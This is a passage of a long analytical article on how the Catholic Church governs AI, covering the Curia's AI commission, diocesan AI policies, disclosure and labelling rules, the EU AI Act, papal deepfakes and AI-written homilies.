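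Several provisions could apply to the whole Church with little change. The courts clause would make sense in any court because it concerns what a judge must do personally. The rule that an official remains solely responsible for a decision prepared with AI would also work elsewhere. A bishop who signs a decree closing a parish could not blame the software that ranked the parishes. The labelling rule would carry over too, although a universal version would need to specify how much AI use requires a label. Catholic hospitals and charities could apply the duty to inform patients and extend it to the other people they serve.

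The workplace rules would need more adaptation. Dioceses are employers like the Governorate, so a canon could require bishops to hire transparently and leave the final choice to a person. But the Governorate follows the city-state's own labour and data protection rules, whereas a diocese in Germany or Brazil must obey national law. A canon could add duties for Church employers but could not release them from that law.

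Other provisions depend on the powers of a state. Dioceses have no police, so they would not need rules on public order and security. A bishop cannot decide who owns the copyright in an AI-generated image, because national law determines that. He could bind suppliers only through contracts, and few dioceses could afford to run their own AI systems to keep data off foreign servers.

Extending the clauses that protect the pope's mission and reputation to the whole Church would be risky. In the city-state they apply to employees and contractors, who can expect an employer to demand some loyalty. In a universal law, they could also apply to a Catholic journalist who uses AI to illustrate a critical article about the Vatican. Canon 212 recognises the right of Catholics to make known their views on the good of the Church, and a ban on AI content that harms the Church's prestige would be hard to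 reconcile with that right.

The city-state also cannot serve as a test of how Rome and the dioceses would share the work, because it has no bishops who might resist a rule, adapt it to local conditions or lack the staff to carry it out. The Governorate could still pass on what it has learned about running an AI policy. *Pope Leo XIV*, from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, lists the Governorate's representatives among the observers on the Curia AI commission, so they could share the half-yearly reports with the commission even if the Governorate never publishes them.

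## The commission preparing guidelines for the Curia and local Churches

The Curia's Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence brings together seven Vatican bodies to coordinate their work on AI. It is preparing guidelines but had published none by early December 2026. The Pillar's August article used the city-state as its precedent and did not mention the commission, although Leo had approved it three months earlier. The commission matters more than the city-state for Church-wide rules because Cardinal Czerny wants its guidelines to reach dioceses, but it can only coordinate and propose.

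### How Leo set it up

Czerny, then prefect of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, discussed AI with Leo at an audience on 3 May 2026. Leo approved the new commission, and on 12 May Czerny signed a rescript recording the decision. The Holy See Press Office published the rescript on 16 May, shortly before Leo presented his encyclical.

The rescript relies on article 28 §5 of *Praedicate Evangelium*, the 2022 constitution with which Francis reorganised the Roman Curia. Article 28 requires dicasteries to examine a matter together when it concerns more than one of them. If the matter calls for frequent consultation, the head of the dicastery that first took it up can establish a special commission with the pope's prior approval. Formally, then, Czerny founded the commission, and Leo approved it and set its terms.

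This is an ordinary way for Vatican offices to cooperate, and they had some need to do so on AI. Dicasteries and academies had held conferences and published texts on the subject for a decade or more without official coordination, according to *America* magazine.

The commission has representatives from four dicasteries:

- Promoting Integral Human Development;
- the Doctrine of the Faith;
- Culture and Education;
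- Communication.

The other three members come from the pontifical academies for life, the natural sciences and the social sciences. The head of each institution chooses its representative, and Leo must approve any change to the list of institutions.

The Secretariat of State, the Secretariat for the Economy and the city-state's Governorate take part as observers, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. The rescript does not mention observers or define their influence. The observers have much of the practical knowledge needed to write guidelines for office work. The Secretariat of State prepares and sends out papal documents, and the Secretariat for the Economy supervises administration across the Curia. The commission would be unwise to decide which chatbots officials may use for confidential letters without consulting these two offices. The full members are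 better placed to judge how AI affects society, education and human dignity.

Leo chose Czerny's dicastery to coordinate the commission for one year, a term he can renew. He will then entrust the role to one of the participating institutions, also for a year. Rotation stops a single office from treating AI as its own subject, but it could also interrupt the drafting. If the guidelines are unfinished when the first year ends in May 2027, Leo will have to either extend the dicastery's term or give the draft to a new coordinator.

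### What the commission can and cannot do

The rescript's one sentence on the commission's work requires the coordinating institution to help members collaborate and exchange information about their AI activities and projects, including "policies on its use within the Holy See". This could mean that the commission should write a common policy, or only that members should tell one another about the policies they already have. Czerny evidently takes the broader view, that the commission should write one. The difference matters little as long as the commission only gives advice, which requires no special power.

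Curia institutions cannot make law on their own authority. Article 30 of *Praedicate Evangelium* also forbids them to depart from universal law except in individual cases and with the pope's specific approval. The rescript gives the commission no power that the dicasteries lack. The commission also has no authority to inspect an office, demand a list of its software, stop a purchase or hear an employee's complaint. The city-state AI commission has a stronger mandate within its small territory, where it drafts laws and monitors systems.

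Francis created an earlier, broadly similar commission through the Holy See's *Chirograph of the Holy Father* (2022), a signed papal letter. It had the much more definite legal task of revising the General Regulations of the Roman Curia to match his new constitution. The Curia AI commission has no legal text to revise and no deadline, and the rescript does not require it to produce anything.

The commission could still have considerable influence by writing a draft that others adopt. If it proposed that Curia officials must not enter personal data into commercial chatbots, for example, Leo could make the rule binding on the Curia, the head of a dicastery could order staff to follow it, or a bishop could enact a similar rule for his diocese.

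The constitution also requires a Curia institution that prepares a general document to send it to other interested institutions for comments and amendments before it reaches the pope. Where the subject requires it, the drafters of important general documents must also take into account the views of bishops' conferences. Guidelines for dioceses everywhere would seem clearly to require this. Consultation could take many months, but the commission might learn, for example, that a small diocese lacks the staff and software to follow a rule written for Rome.

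### The first six months

The commission first met on 17 June 2026 in Palazzo San Calisto, a Vatican office building in Rome. Members presented their own work on AI and broadly agreed that the commission should coordinate and reflect on the use of AI inside the Holy See's institutions, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026). They also agreed that it should support the many initiatives on AI and help people judge them. Members wanted to talk with universities, scientists, businesses and bishops' conferences as well.

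The commission's first steps "could include" mapping existing initiatives, collecting the subjects each institution considered important, and working on guidelines for the use of AI within the Holy See. Members thought a website might help them share information and agreed to meet again in mid-July.

By December the plans had grown. Czerny told Rome Reports, a news agency that covers the Vatican, that he hoped to propose guidelines for the Holy See and the Curia and also for local Churches, so that their administrators, priests and ordinary members would use AI well. He said the commission was meeting about once a month, was planning a website, and intended to contact dioceses in different countries to learn what they were already doing and tell them about its own work. Rome Reports published the remarks on 6 December, and InfoVaticana summarised them.

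Czerny had already suggested this wider scope in May, when he wrote to America magazine that the commission would help the Curia address AI "both internally and for the whole Church, and the whole world". But the June statement mentioned guidelines only for use within the Holy See, and the rescript refers only to policies there. Czerny has said he intends guidelines for local Churches, but Leo has not publicly ordered them.

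Czerny gave the commission three aims: to coordinate the Vatican's existing work, to help draft guidelines, and to engage with people interested in the encyclical. He said the guidelines should centre on the human person and the common good, but almost any Catholic document on AI would start there, so this gives little indication of their content. He did not give a publication date or say who would approve the text, according to InfoVaticana's account. Contact with dioceses may be the most useful part of the plan, because some already have AI policies and the commission could ask which rules people follow before recommending any to others.

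Czerny's position has changed since May. Sister Alessandra Smerilli, who had been the dicastery's secretary, became its prefect on 1 September, as the Holy See Press Office (2026) had announced on 30 June. She then entrusted the coordination of the commission to Czerny, who is now prefect emeritus. InfoVaticana still called him prefect in December, and Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms of slavery’ in AI age* called him the commission's president in November, though the rescript creates no president. Czerny coordinates on the dicastery's behalf, so his role depends on Smerilli's mandate and on Leo leaving the coordination with her dicastery.

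### The departments that are not members

The Pillar expected rules on several subjects handled by departments with no seat on the commission. The table lists the main such departments and their responsibilities under *Praedicate Evangelium*.

| Body | Responsibilities | AI questions within its field |
|---|---|---|
| Dicastery for Divine Worship and the Discipline of the Sacraments | Regulates the liturgy and supports bodies that promote sacred music and art | Homilies, hymns and images used in worship |
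| Dicastery for the Clergy | Deals with the ministry, life and training of diocesan priests and deacons | AI in seminaries and in a priest's daily work |
| Dicastery for Legislative Texts | Interprets Church law, looks for gaps in it and checks the drafting of rules | The wording of a canon or decree on AI |
| Apostolic Signatura | Acts as the Church's supreme court and oversees how other tribunals work | AI use by judges, advocates and court staff |
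| Roman Rota | Hears appeals and guides lower courts through its decisions | Appeals in which a party objects to a judge's use of AI |

The commission can still discuss these subjects. It could recommend that a priest take personal responsibility for whatever he preaches, or that a judge read the evidence himself. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith is a member and could comment on the religious teaching involved. But if Rome wanted to go beyond advice and issue an instruction on homilies, the worship department would be the natural choice to write it, perhaps with the clergy department. The Signatura can already supervise tribunals and censure officials and advocates. Because the commission has no liturgists or judges, its guidelines will probably stay general on both subjects.

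The Dicastery for Legislative Texts is not a member of the commission, but the commission can still get its legal advice, because other Curia bodies can ask the dicastery to help with instructions and similar texts. Article 178 of *Praedicate Evangelium* also gives the dicastery the task of finding gaps in Church law and proposing to the pope how to fill them. It could therefore propose a canon on AI to him without going through the commission.

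The absence of the Dicastery for Bishops from the commission may matter more for guidelines aimed at local Churches. That dicastery studies the five-yearly reports of many of the world's bishops and, after their visits to Rome, sends them written conclusions and suggestions. The Dicastery for Evangelization has similar responsibilities for dioceses in mission territories. Both could ask bishops about AI through an existing procedure, whereas the commission has to build its contacts with dioceses from the beginning. The departments for the Eastern Churches and for religious orders are also absent, although orders run many Catholic schools and hospitals.

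There is a reasonable case for the short list, because AI touches the work of nearly every Vatican department and including them all would almost mean convening the whole Curia. Seven members can meet monthly and agree on general principles, and the specialised departments can then write rules for their own fields. The danger is that those departments will treat the principles as someone else's. Leo could reduce this risk by adding the worship department and the Signatura as members, or the commission could invite them while it is still drafting. If two departments later disagreed about which was responsible for an AI question, the Signatura would decide unless Leo chose to do so himself.

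### What the Holy See does with AI

The commission's proposal to map existing initiatives suggests that nobody in the Curia had a complete list of them in June. The known initiatives pose very different risks.

One of the most visible is *La Basilica di San Pietro: AI-Enhanced Experience*, a digital model of St Peter's. Catholic News Service ran an image from it with its report on the city-state's guidelines. The basilica's administration and Microsoft presented the model in November 2024. They made it from a very large set of photographs, using AI to help assemble it and find damage such as cracks. Visitors can explore the building online, and conservators can use the same data to plan repairs. A mistake could mislead a visitor about a mosaic or send a restorer to the wrong place, but people can check the model against the building.

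Researchers from Roma Tre University have worked with the Vatican's archives on *In Codice Ratio*, a project that trains software to transcribe handwriting in medieval papal registers. The main risk is that the software misreads a word and a historian repeats the error. The commission could sensibly ask the archives to label machine transcriptions as such and to keep the scanned page next to them.

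Church bodies are also teaching people to use AI. The Pontifical Missionary Union, which promotes missionary training, accepted a proposal from the Polish branch of the Pontifical Mission Societies for a step-by-step online course on AI in missionary work. The schedule in Fides News Agency's *New online seminar on the use of artificial intelligence in missionary animation* (2026) lists the third session for 30 April 2026. People who take such a course may well use commercial software on their own computers, outside any Vatican network, so guidelines that covered only the Curia's offices would give them little help.

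The Secretariat for the Economy and the Labour Office of the Apostolic See, which deals with staff matters, held a seminar on AI on 2 March 2026. Speakers discussed the cultural, technical and ethical aspects of AI, according to Vatican City State's *Seminar of the Labor Office of the Apostolic See*. The seminar shows that the Labour Office is paying attention to AI, but not that it uses it. The commission would need the Labour Office's help with any rule on how managers may use AI to select or assess staff, but the office is neither a member nor one of the three observers.

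Translation and media work call for more caution than a virtual tour, because readers treat what the Vatican publishes as official. If a translator used AI on a papal decree and missed an error, a recommendation in the Italian text could become an obligation in the English one. The Dicastery for Communication, which runs the Holy See's media, is a member of the commission and could test a checking procedure in its newsroom. But it follows the Secretariat of State's directions on official announcements about the pope's acts, so both bodies would need to agree on a rule for AI in papal documents.

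## Disclosing AI use in Church documents and communications

The Catholic Church has no general guidance on when a Curia office or a diocese should tell readers that it used AI. The Pillar pointed this out in August 2026, along with the fact that diocesan policies do not consistently require disclosure. Someone who receives a letter from a diocese therefore usually cannot tell whether an official wrote it, revised a chatbot's draft, or signed the draft after a quick look.

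The site suggested that Leo could put a duty of disclosure in Book III of the Code, which covers the Church's teaching function. That would suit a bishop's pastoral letter or a catechism but would be odd for fundraising appeals, photographs of the bishop or letters that turn down a parishioner's request. Readers may care just as much about AI use in these, so a general decree outside the Code could cover more of what Church offices publish.

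### What dioceses already require

Few American dioceses had put an AI policy online by late August 2026, according to a comparison by The Pillar. The published policies mostly require that a person check whatever the software produces and that staff keep confidential information out of it. They differ on how much of the writing staff may leave to AI, and few require staff to label AI use.

The Diocese of Biloxi, Mississippi, has one of the strictest policies. Bishop Kihneman established it by decree, effective 1 January 2026. *Decree of Promulgation* (2025), published in the diocesan newspaper, Gulf Pine Catholic, announced it to clergy, members of religious orders, employees and volunteers. Employees need their supervisor's express authorisation to use AI. They may then use it to proofread, summarise or do preliminary research, but not to write a first draft. Any work that AI helped to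 create must carry a label explaining how it was used. Because the policy prohibits more ambitious uses, most labels in Biloxi will disclose modest ones.

The Archdiocese of Seattle's *Archdiocesan AI Policy* (2026), written for parishes and schools, applies controls much earlier, before staff use a tool. A teacher or parish secretary who wants to use an AI tool must send a written request describing the purpose, the data involved and the expected result. The pastor, the principal or someone they designate then checks the tool's licence, privacy terms and fit with Catholic teaching, and must document any approval. A parish that files these requests already has most of an AI register. But the policy does not require staff to tell readers that they used AI. It recommends Microsoft's Copilot for drafting official correspondence and legal documents, so a parish could send a largely machine-written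 letter without saying so and still comply.

The Archdiocese of Los Angeles' policy, *Artificial Intelligence and the Use of Generative AI*, applies to everyone who works, volunteers or ministers there and uses generative AI for archdiocesan business, even on a personal device. Users must check facts against other trusted sources before sharing AI-generated text. Labelling appears only in a passage on audits, as something the technology department or a local institution may do. The archdiocese also forbids employees to impersonate anyone or use a person's name or likeness without express permission.

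The Archdiocese of Saint Paul and Minneapolis' *Acceptable Use and Responsibility Policy for Electronic Communications* (2026) is mostly about email and devices, and covers AI in one paragraph and one prohibition. Users must verify AI content and may not present it as factual without human review. They also may not use AI to produce "deceptive or malicious content". The argument that an undisclosed AI letter is deceptive is weak if the person who signed it had read it and agreed with it.

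In August 2026, Archbishop Josafá Menezes da Silva of Aracaju, in north-eastern Brazil, issued rules that require a label on all content that AI has generated or manipulated, according to Narjara's *Brazil archbishop establishes rules for use of AI in archdiocesan communications*.

| Diocese | Whom the policy addresses | Human review | Disclosure to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biloxi | Clergy, religious, employees, volunteers | Required for all AI content | Required, with an indication of how AI was used |
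| Seattle | Parish and school staff, volunteers | Required before publication or use in a decision | Not required |
| Los Angeles | Everyone who uses generative AI for archdiocesan work | Required before using or forwarding output | Not required; auditors may add labels |
| Saint Paul and Minneapolis | Users of archdiocesan systems, or of personal devices for archdiocesan work | Required before presenting output as factual | Not required |
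| Aracaju | Clergy, lay ministers and all the faithful | Required before publishing artwork made with AI | Required for all generated or manipulated content |

The rules on confidential data differ mainly in who can make exceptions. Biloxi allows no use of AI systems with donor information, staff email or pictures of minors. Los Angeles allows restricted information in tools that the archdiocese provides or expressly approves, while in Saint Paul and Minneapolis a manager can authorise it. Seattle forbids the use of free AI services for sacramental records, counselling notes and similar material, and never allows anyone to train outside models on parishioners' data. A label disclosing AI use would not protect the people in those files, because readers see it only after the software has processed the data.

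Of the three American policies quoted directly here, only the Saint Paul and Minneapolis policy sets out penalties. They range from loss of access to dismissal or "referral for canonical review", which could bring a priest's conduct before Church authorities. Los Angeles tells staff to report violations and forbids retaliation against those who do. Seattle makes local leaders responsible and has the archdiocese's technology staff review the tools periodically.

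Austria's bishops' conference set up a working group under Bishop Hermann Glettler of Innsbruck in November 2025 (Österreichische Bischofskonferenz, 2026). A year later, it adopted its first framework for AI in the Church and its institutions, which covers the whole country. Each diocese must appoint someone responsible for AI. According to the bishops' statement in Kathpress' *Pfarrgemeinderatswahlen, KI-Regeln, Lebensschutz, Familien, Klimaschutz, Personalia*, in worship, preaching and pastoral care AI may only support people and may not replace human relationships. The statement does not mention labels.

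The Austrian framework was to apply once the bishops' conference published it in its next gazette. The bishops did not mention the mandate and review from Rome that canon 455 requires, so the text may bind only where a bishop enacts it for his own diocese. In Switzerland, the Catholic bishops and Reformed, Old Catholic and evangelical bodies jointly issued ten ethical guidelines on AI in October, as Kathpress' *Schweizer Kirchen legen "Zehn Gebote" zum Umgang mit KI vor* reports.

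### Faces and voices in Aracaju

The Brazilian archbishop's rules are most detailed on images and recordings of real people. They forbid anyone to attribute to real people words, actions, looks or circumstances that are not genuine. They also forbid using generative AI to simulate a bishop, priest or deacon if the result replaces his actual photograph or could pass for an authentic picture, and simulating his voice in a message he did not originally deliver.

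A parish therefore cannot use AI to turn a poor snapshot of its new priest into a good portrait, even with his consent and a label. It can crop or brighten the snapshot, since the rules prohibit only significant changes to a person's features. It can also use AI to make a poster background, which is one of nine uses the archbishop permits. Almost all of them concern graphic design: backgrounds, textures, abstract elements, illustrations, layouts, colours, composition, editing and visual concepts.

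Dubbing is harder to classify. Suppose the archbishop records a message in Portuguese and an assistant uses software to reproduce it in Spanish with his voice. He delivered the message but never spoke the Spanish words. The ban on simulated voices might not apply, but the wider ban on attributing false speech to a real person might. To be safe, an office could use subtitles or a human interpreter.

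The labelling duty is much broader than the bans and also appears to cover text. It applies to "any and all content" that AI generates or manipulates, "especially" where its use could change how people perceive reality. Read literally, it requires the same label on an AI-drawn border around a Mass timetable as on an AI-written article. The archbishop could have limited the label to cases where a reader might be misled, but every parish volunteer would then have had to judge which content qualified.

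He based the rules particularly on Leo's message for the 60th World Communications Day. According to Narjara, Leo warned in that message that AI can fabricate "parallel realities" and usurp people's faces and voices. The Aracaju rules are an early example of a bishop turning Leo's general teaching on AI into specific duties without waiting for Rome.

### Fake videos and recordings of the pope

A diocesan rule can stop a parish from publishing fakes of its bishop, but most fakes of the pope come from people the Church has no practical way to control. In March 2023, many people online believed that an image of Francis in a white puffer jacket, generated with the program Midjourney, was real. Two years later, soon after Leo's election, a video appeared to show him addressing Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso. Vatican News, the Holy See's news service, reported that the video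 was fake.

Leo also discussed such imitations in an interview with the journalist Elise Ann Allen, published in September 2025. He mentioned a fake video of himself falling down a flight of stairs. He also said that someone had asked for permission to create an artificial pope that would give website visitors a personal audience. He refused, and said that the pope is high on the list of people who should not be represented by an avatar.

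The Vatican has responded publicly mostly with denials and warnings. Andrew Chesnut, who holds a chair in Catholic studies at Virginia Commonwealth University, told Axios that Vatican officials are very worried about the rapid growth of faked voices and videos. Axios found no public evidence of a Vatican "truth engine" to authenticate information, despite online speculation that the Vatican might build one.

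Readers can already check many statements attributed to the pope against the Holy See's published texts. This works well for formal speeches but badly for short clips of private remarks, which may be genuine even without an official text. The Vatican could attach a cryptographic signature to its own recordings so that anyone could verify who issued a file and whether someone has since altered it. However, many copies on social media would lose the signature, and most viewers would never look for it.

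Labels are even less useful against forgers, who have no reason to add them. Labelling could also lead viewers to assume that any unlabelled video is real. A ban like the one in Aracaju would help more. If no Vatican office used a synthetic version of the pope's voice, the press office could disown any such recording without asking every department whether it had made one. Under a labelling rule, the press office would still have to check that the recording wasn't a Vatican production with its label removed.

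### The European Union's transparency duties

Dioceses in the European Union also have to follow civil law on disclosure. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets several transparency duties, which apply from 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. Some fall on *providers*, the companies or bodies that develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and that software can detect that the output is artificially generated. A diocese that offers a catechism chatbot under its own name might count as a provider.

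More often a diocese will be a *deployer*, someone who uses an AI system at work. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic AI video of a bishop opening a school he never visited would need a disclosure. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a notice that does not spoil the work.

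The rule for text is weaker. Deployers must disclose AI-generated or manipulated text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They need not do so if the text has undergone human review or editorial control, provided that a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A diocesan newspaper whose editor checks an AI-written report and answers for it can print the report without a label. A diocesan website that automatically publishes AI summaries of the week's news cannot rely on the exception, because nobody reviews them. Deepfakes have no equivalent exception, so a bishop who approves a fake video of himself must still have it labelled.

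It is uncertain how much Church writing concerns "matters of public interest". A statement on abortion law surely does, but a reflection on the rosary may not. According to *Bayernoffensive*, a weekly review of data protection in the churches, the German diocese of Augsburg settled this for its own staff with an ordinance that took effect on 1 October 2026 and declares the mission of the Catholic Church of Augsburg a matter of public interest within the meaning of Article 50(4) (fxneumann, 2026). EU courts need not accept this reading, but diocesan employees can no longer argue that religious texts fall outside the disclosure duty.

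fxneumann calls this an elegant solution, because the diocese did not have to write detailed transparency rules of its own. It is certainly economical. But if Augsburg adopts the European duty, it presumably adopts the exception for human review too, and an office that checks its texts properly would then seldom have to label any. The diocese relies more on control in advance. Its technology department and an AI officer examine each system before it goes on a list of approved tools, and the ordinance sets out the purposes for which staff may use freely available ones.

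Four of Germany's five Catholic data protection supervisors are surveying randomly selected Church institutions about their use of AI, according to the same review. The survey covers AI systems that process personal data, so it may miss a press office that drafts public statements with a chatbot. Bishops could still learn from it how common such tools are before they decide what to require.

### What a disclosure rule would have to settle

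Correcting a misplaced letter does not change the author's meaning, and so many people use spelling checkers that readers would learn almost nothing from a label. But some writing assistants also rewrite whole sentences, and a disclosure rule that exempted anything sold as a spelling tool would exempt those rewrites too. It would be better to exempt spelling corrections that leave the wording otherwise unchanged.

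Translation deserves separate treatment because readers may rely on a text they cannot compare with the original. A useful note would identify the authoritative language and indicate whether a person checked the translation. In research, a chatbot might find a quotation from Augustine. If an aide confirms it in an edition of his works, none of the chatbot's wording reaches the reader. If nobody confirms it, the quotation may be invented, and disclosing the use of AI would be a poor substitute for checking the source.

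Disclosure matters most when AI helps draft a text, because the software may choose the arguments and their order as well as the words. Under canon 753, bishops are authentic teachers of the faith, and Catholics owe their teaching religious respect. A Catholic might reasonably want to know whether a bishop developed an argument himself or approved one that a chatbot generated.

A good objection to disclosure is that bishops have long signed texts drafted by secretaries and theologians, and nobody expects a footnote naming them. On this view, a bishop's signature means that he accepts responsibility for the text, whoever or whatever drafted it. But a bishop can ask a human drafter why a passage is there and what its source was, whereas a chatbot may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it produced the passage. This is a strong reason to check AI drafts carefully, but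 a weaker reason to tell the public about them. A stronger reason for disclosure is that many readers still assume a person wrote what they are reading, and the Church benefits from that assumption if it stays silent.

The Catholic Media Association, a North American professional body for Catholic publishers and journalists, advises disclosure when AI plays a *significant role* in creating content (*Leading with transparency and accountability when using AI*). *Catholic Media Association releases new AI guidelines to keep 'human dignity' central* (Christian, 2025) reports that the association's October 2025 guidelines also call for disclosure when AI generates editorial or creative content. Editors can apply this standard sensibly, but they may differ on when it requires disclosure.

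One way to reduce the uncertainty is to state publicly which content is AI-generated. *AI Policy & Disclosure*, from the Episcopal Diocese of the Great Lakes, an American diocese outside the Catholic Church, states that the diocese's publications contain no AI-generated content except captions and alt text (image descriptions that software reads aloud to blind readers), both of which people correct. A diocese that keeps such a statement up to date does not need to label every caption.

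Disclosures can also be too vague. One of the association's sample statements says that an article "was developed with the assistance of AI tools" and that editors reviewed and approved it. "Assistance" could mean anything from correcting a comma to writing a complete draft. Readers would learn more from a sentence that names the task, such as "A chatbot wrote the first draft of this report from the minutes of the meeting, and the parish council's secretary corrected it." The association's ethics committee followed its own advice by explaining that it generated its samples with ChatGPT and then substantially revised them.

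A disclosure should also make clear who is responsible for the text. Canon 474 already requires the bishop or other authority who issues an official act with legal effect to sign it. For an unsigned newsletter or web page, the rule could require the name of an office or editor. Keeping records of AI outputs helps if someone later complains. The diocese of Paterson, New Jersey, requires staff to archive these outputs under its ordinary record-keeping rules, so an official there could compare a chatbot's draft with the published text.

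### A pastoral letter under three thresholds

Suppose a bishop wants to publish an eight-page pastoral letter on poverty. He writes six pages himself. A chatbot drafts the other two, on local housing, using statistics from the diocesan charity, and he revises the draft. An aide uses AI to find papal quotations and checks each one. A program corrects the spelling. Translation software produces Spanish and Vietnamese versions. A priest checks the Spanish, but nobody in the office reads Vietnamese.

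| Use of AI in the letter | Disclose any use | Disclose a significant role | Disclose only unreviewed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the spelling | Yes | No | No |
| Finding quotations, which the aide checks | Yes | No | No |
| Drafting two pages, which the bishop revises | Yes | Yes | No |
| Translating into Spanish, with a priest's check | Yes | Yes | No |
| Translating into Vietnamese, with no check | Yes | Yes | Yes |

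If the bishop must disclose any use of AI, his staff don't have to decide which uses to disclose, but the note becomes a list of five items. His next letter would probably need a similar list. Readers would soon stop looking at the lists, and would pay no more attention to the two machine-drafted pages than to the spelling. This threshold is close to Biloxi's labelling rule, although Biloxi would not have let the chatbot draft the two pages.

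A duty to disclose only a significant role would produce a shorter note. The bishop could state that AI wrote a first draft of the section on housing, which he revised, and produced both translations, and that a priest checked the Spanish one. But an aide who dislikes disclosure could call two pages out of eight insignificant. A few fixed examples would prevent most of these arguments. The rule could treat any AI-drafted passage longer than a paragraph as significant, along with any complete AI translation.

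The last threshold follows the exception in Article 50. The English letter needs no note because the bishop reviewed all of it and takes responsibility for it. Only Vietnamese readers, whom an error is most likely to mislead, are told that AI was involved. This rule is the easiest to defend if a signature means only that the bishop takes responsibility. However, English readers would assume that he composed the housing section, and some would feel deceived if they learned that he had not.

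The middle option, with the fixed examples, seems best for teaching documents. The narrower European rule is probably enough for routine notices and forms, where readers care whether the information is right but hardly care who phrased it. A Church office could record the remaining uses in an internal register without announcing them.

### Whether disclosure lowers trust

Officials may hesitate to disclose AI use because they expect readers to trust them less. Experiments suggest that this happens in other fields. *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (Toff and Simon, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,483 people in the United States read AI-generated news articles, with or without a label identifying them as AI-generated. On average, participants found the labelled news less trustworthy, although they did not judge the articles themselves less accurate or fair. The loss of trust was concentrated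 among people who already trusted the news more, and it largely disappeared when the article listed the sources used to generate it.

If Catholics respond in the same way, AI labels could reduce trust in a bishop most among the parishioners who now trust him most. A list of sources would be easy to add to a pastoral letter, since such letters usually have footnotes.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi ran two online experiments with 4,976 American and British participants for *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024). An AI label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. It arose because participants took the label to mean that AI had written the headline without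 human supervision. This is good evidence against a bare label such as the "IA" that the Vatican City State guidelines prescribe, since readers would trust a machine-drafted text less even if a bishop had revised it, on the mistaken assumption that no one had.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found the same problem in working relationships. Across thirteen experiments, people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Students, for example, trusted a professor about 16% less if the professor disclosed using AI for grading. But trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the use. An office that stays silent therefore risks losing more trust than it would by disclosing, and the risk of exposure grows as more staff know how it writes its letters.

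None of these experiments tested how Catholics respond to a text from their bishop. Readers might forgive AI use more readily in a bishop they know than in a newspaper, or they might object to it more because they expect a pastor to give his own thoughts. A diocese could find out cheaply by sending parishioners the same newsletter article with different notes about AI use, then telling them about the comparison.

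The penalty for disclosing AI use is also a reason to require disclosure. If disclosure is voluntary, a priest who admits that a chatbot drafted his newsletter looks worse than a colleague who uses it just as much and keeps quiet. A common rule would reduce this disadvantage if superiors occasionally checked compliance, and individual offices would no longer have to decide for themselves whether to disclose. Leo could require such a rule everywhere and let bishops choose the exact wording for their own readers.

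## Homilies written with AI

A homily is the talk a priest or deacon gives at Mass after the Bible readings, to explain them and apply them to his listeners' lives. It is harder to check who wrote a homily than who wrote a pastoral letter, because most people hear a homily once and never see the text. A parishioner can reread a letter and ask the bishop's office who drafted it. The Pillar wrote in August that a growing number of Catholics had told it about homilies that sounded as if a chatbot had written them. It considered preaching an obvious place for Leo to begin if he decides to regulate AI in sacred settings.

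### Who may preach, and under whose rules

Canon 767, in Book III of the Code of Canon Law, describes the homily as the pre-eminent form of preaching and part of the liturgy itself, and reserves it to a priest or deacon. Canon 766 allows lay people to preach in church in some circumstances, but they may not give the homily. Under a norm of the US bishops, reproduced by the liturgical publication Adoremus, a diocesan bishop may never make an exception to this rule. The norm cites a 1987 ruling by the Vatican body that then interpreted the Code.

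Canon lawyers explain the ruling by noting that a bishop can often dispense from a purely disciplinary rule, but this one also expresses what a homily is. The homily belongs to the liturgy, where priests and deacons act by virtue of their ordination. Canon 762 similarly links preaching to ordination, with its reference to the word of God that people rightly expect "from the mouth of priests".

Canon 767 also requires a priest to give a homily at every Sunday and holy-day Mass with a congregation, unless a grave cause excuses him, and this weekly deadline makes a chatbot tempting. In Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025), Naomi Sease Carriker, a Lutheran pastor in North Carolina, compared the task to writing a small research paper every week. Some clergy regard that work as part of their vocation, while others would rather spend the time with people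 who need them.

Canon 756 makes the bishop the moderator of the whole ministry of the word in his diocese, and canon 772 requires everyone who preaches there to follow his norms, including priests from religious orders, even those whose houses he can rarely inspect. Under canon 764, priests and deacons may normally preach anywhere, but the competent *ordinary*, usually the bishop or his vicar, can restrict or withdraw that permission. A bishop could therefore forbid AI-written homilies on his own authority. Biloxi's ban on AI first drafts may already cover them.

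### Leo's advice to the priests of Rome

When Leo met the clergy of the diocese of Rome on 19 February 2026, a priest asked him how the Church could be effective in a culture that pushes religion to the margins. Leo answered that a priest must first get to know the community he serves. He then brought up AI himself, inviting the priests to "resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence", according to the official text of *Audience with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome* (Leo XIV, 2026).

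His first reason was that the brain, like a muscle, weakens without use. He put more weight on the second, that a true homily shares the faith and "AI will never be able to share the faith". He said people want to see a priest's own experience of having known and loved Christ, which the priest has to cultivate continuously, above all through prayer.

Leo's two reasons apply to somewhat different uses of AI. If priests need to exercise their minds, that is a reason not to let a chatbot plan a homily, even if the priest believes everything in the plan. The need to share faith counts most against a text that the priest has not made his own, and hardly at all against using software to find a half-remembered passage. Leo's word "prepare" could cover all of these uses, but the National Catholic Reporter and others summarised him as telling priests not to *write* homilies with AI. Leo did not say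 whether any use was acceptable.

The remark has no legal force because Leo never promulgated it as law, and he phrased it as an invitation. But Rome Reports' *What is the urgent priority for today?* (2026) pointed out that he was speaking to these priests as their local bishop as well as the pope. He could therefore use canon 772 to make the advice binding only in Rome and see how it works before deciding on wider rules. Other bishops can cite the remark in their own norms, much as the archbishop of Aracaju based his rules on one of Leo's messages.

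### What "principal author" would mean

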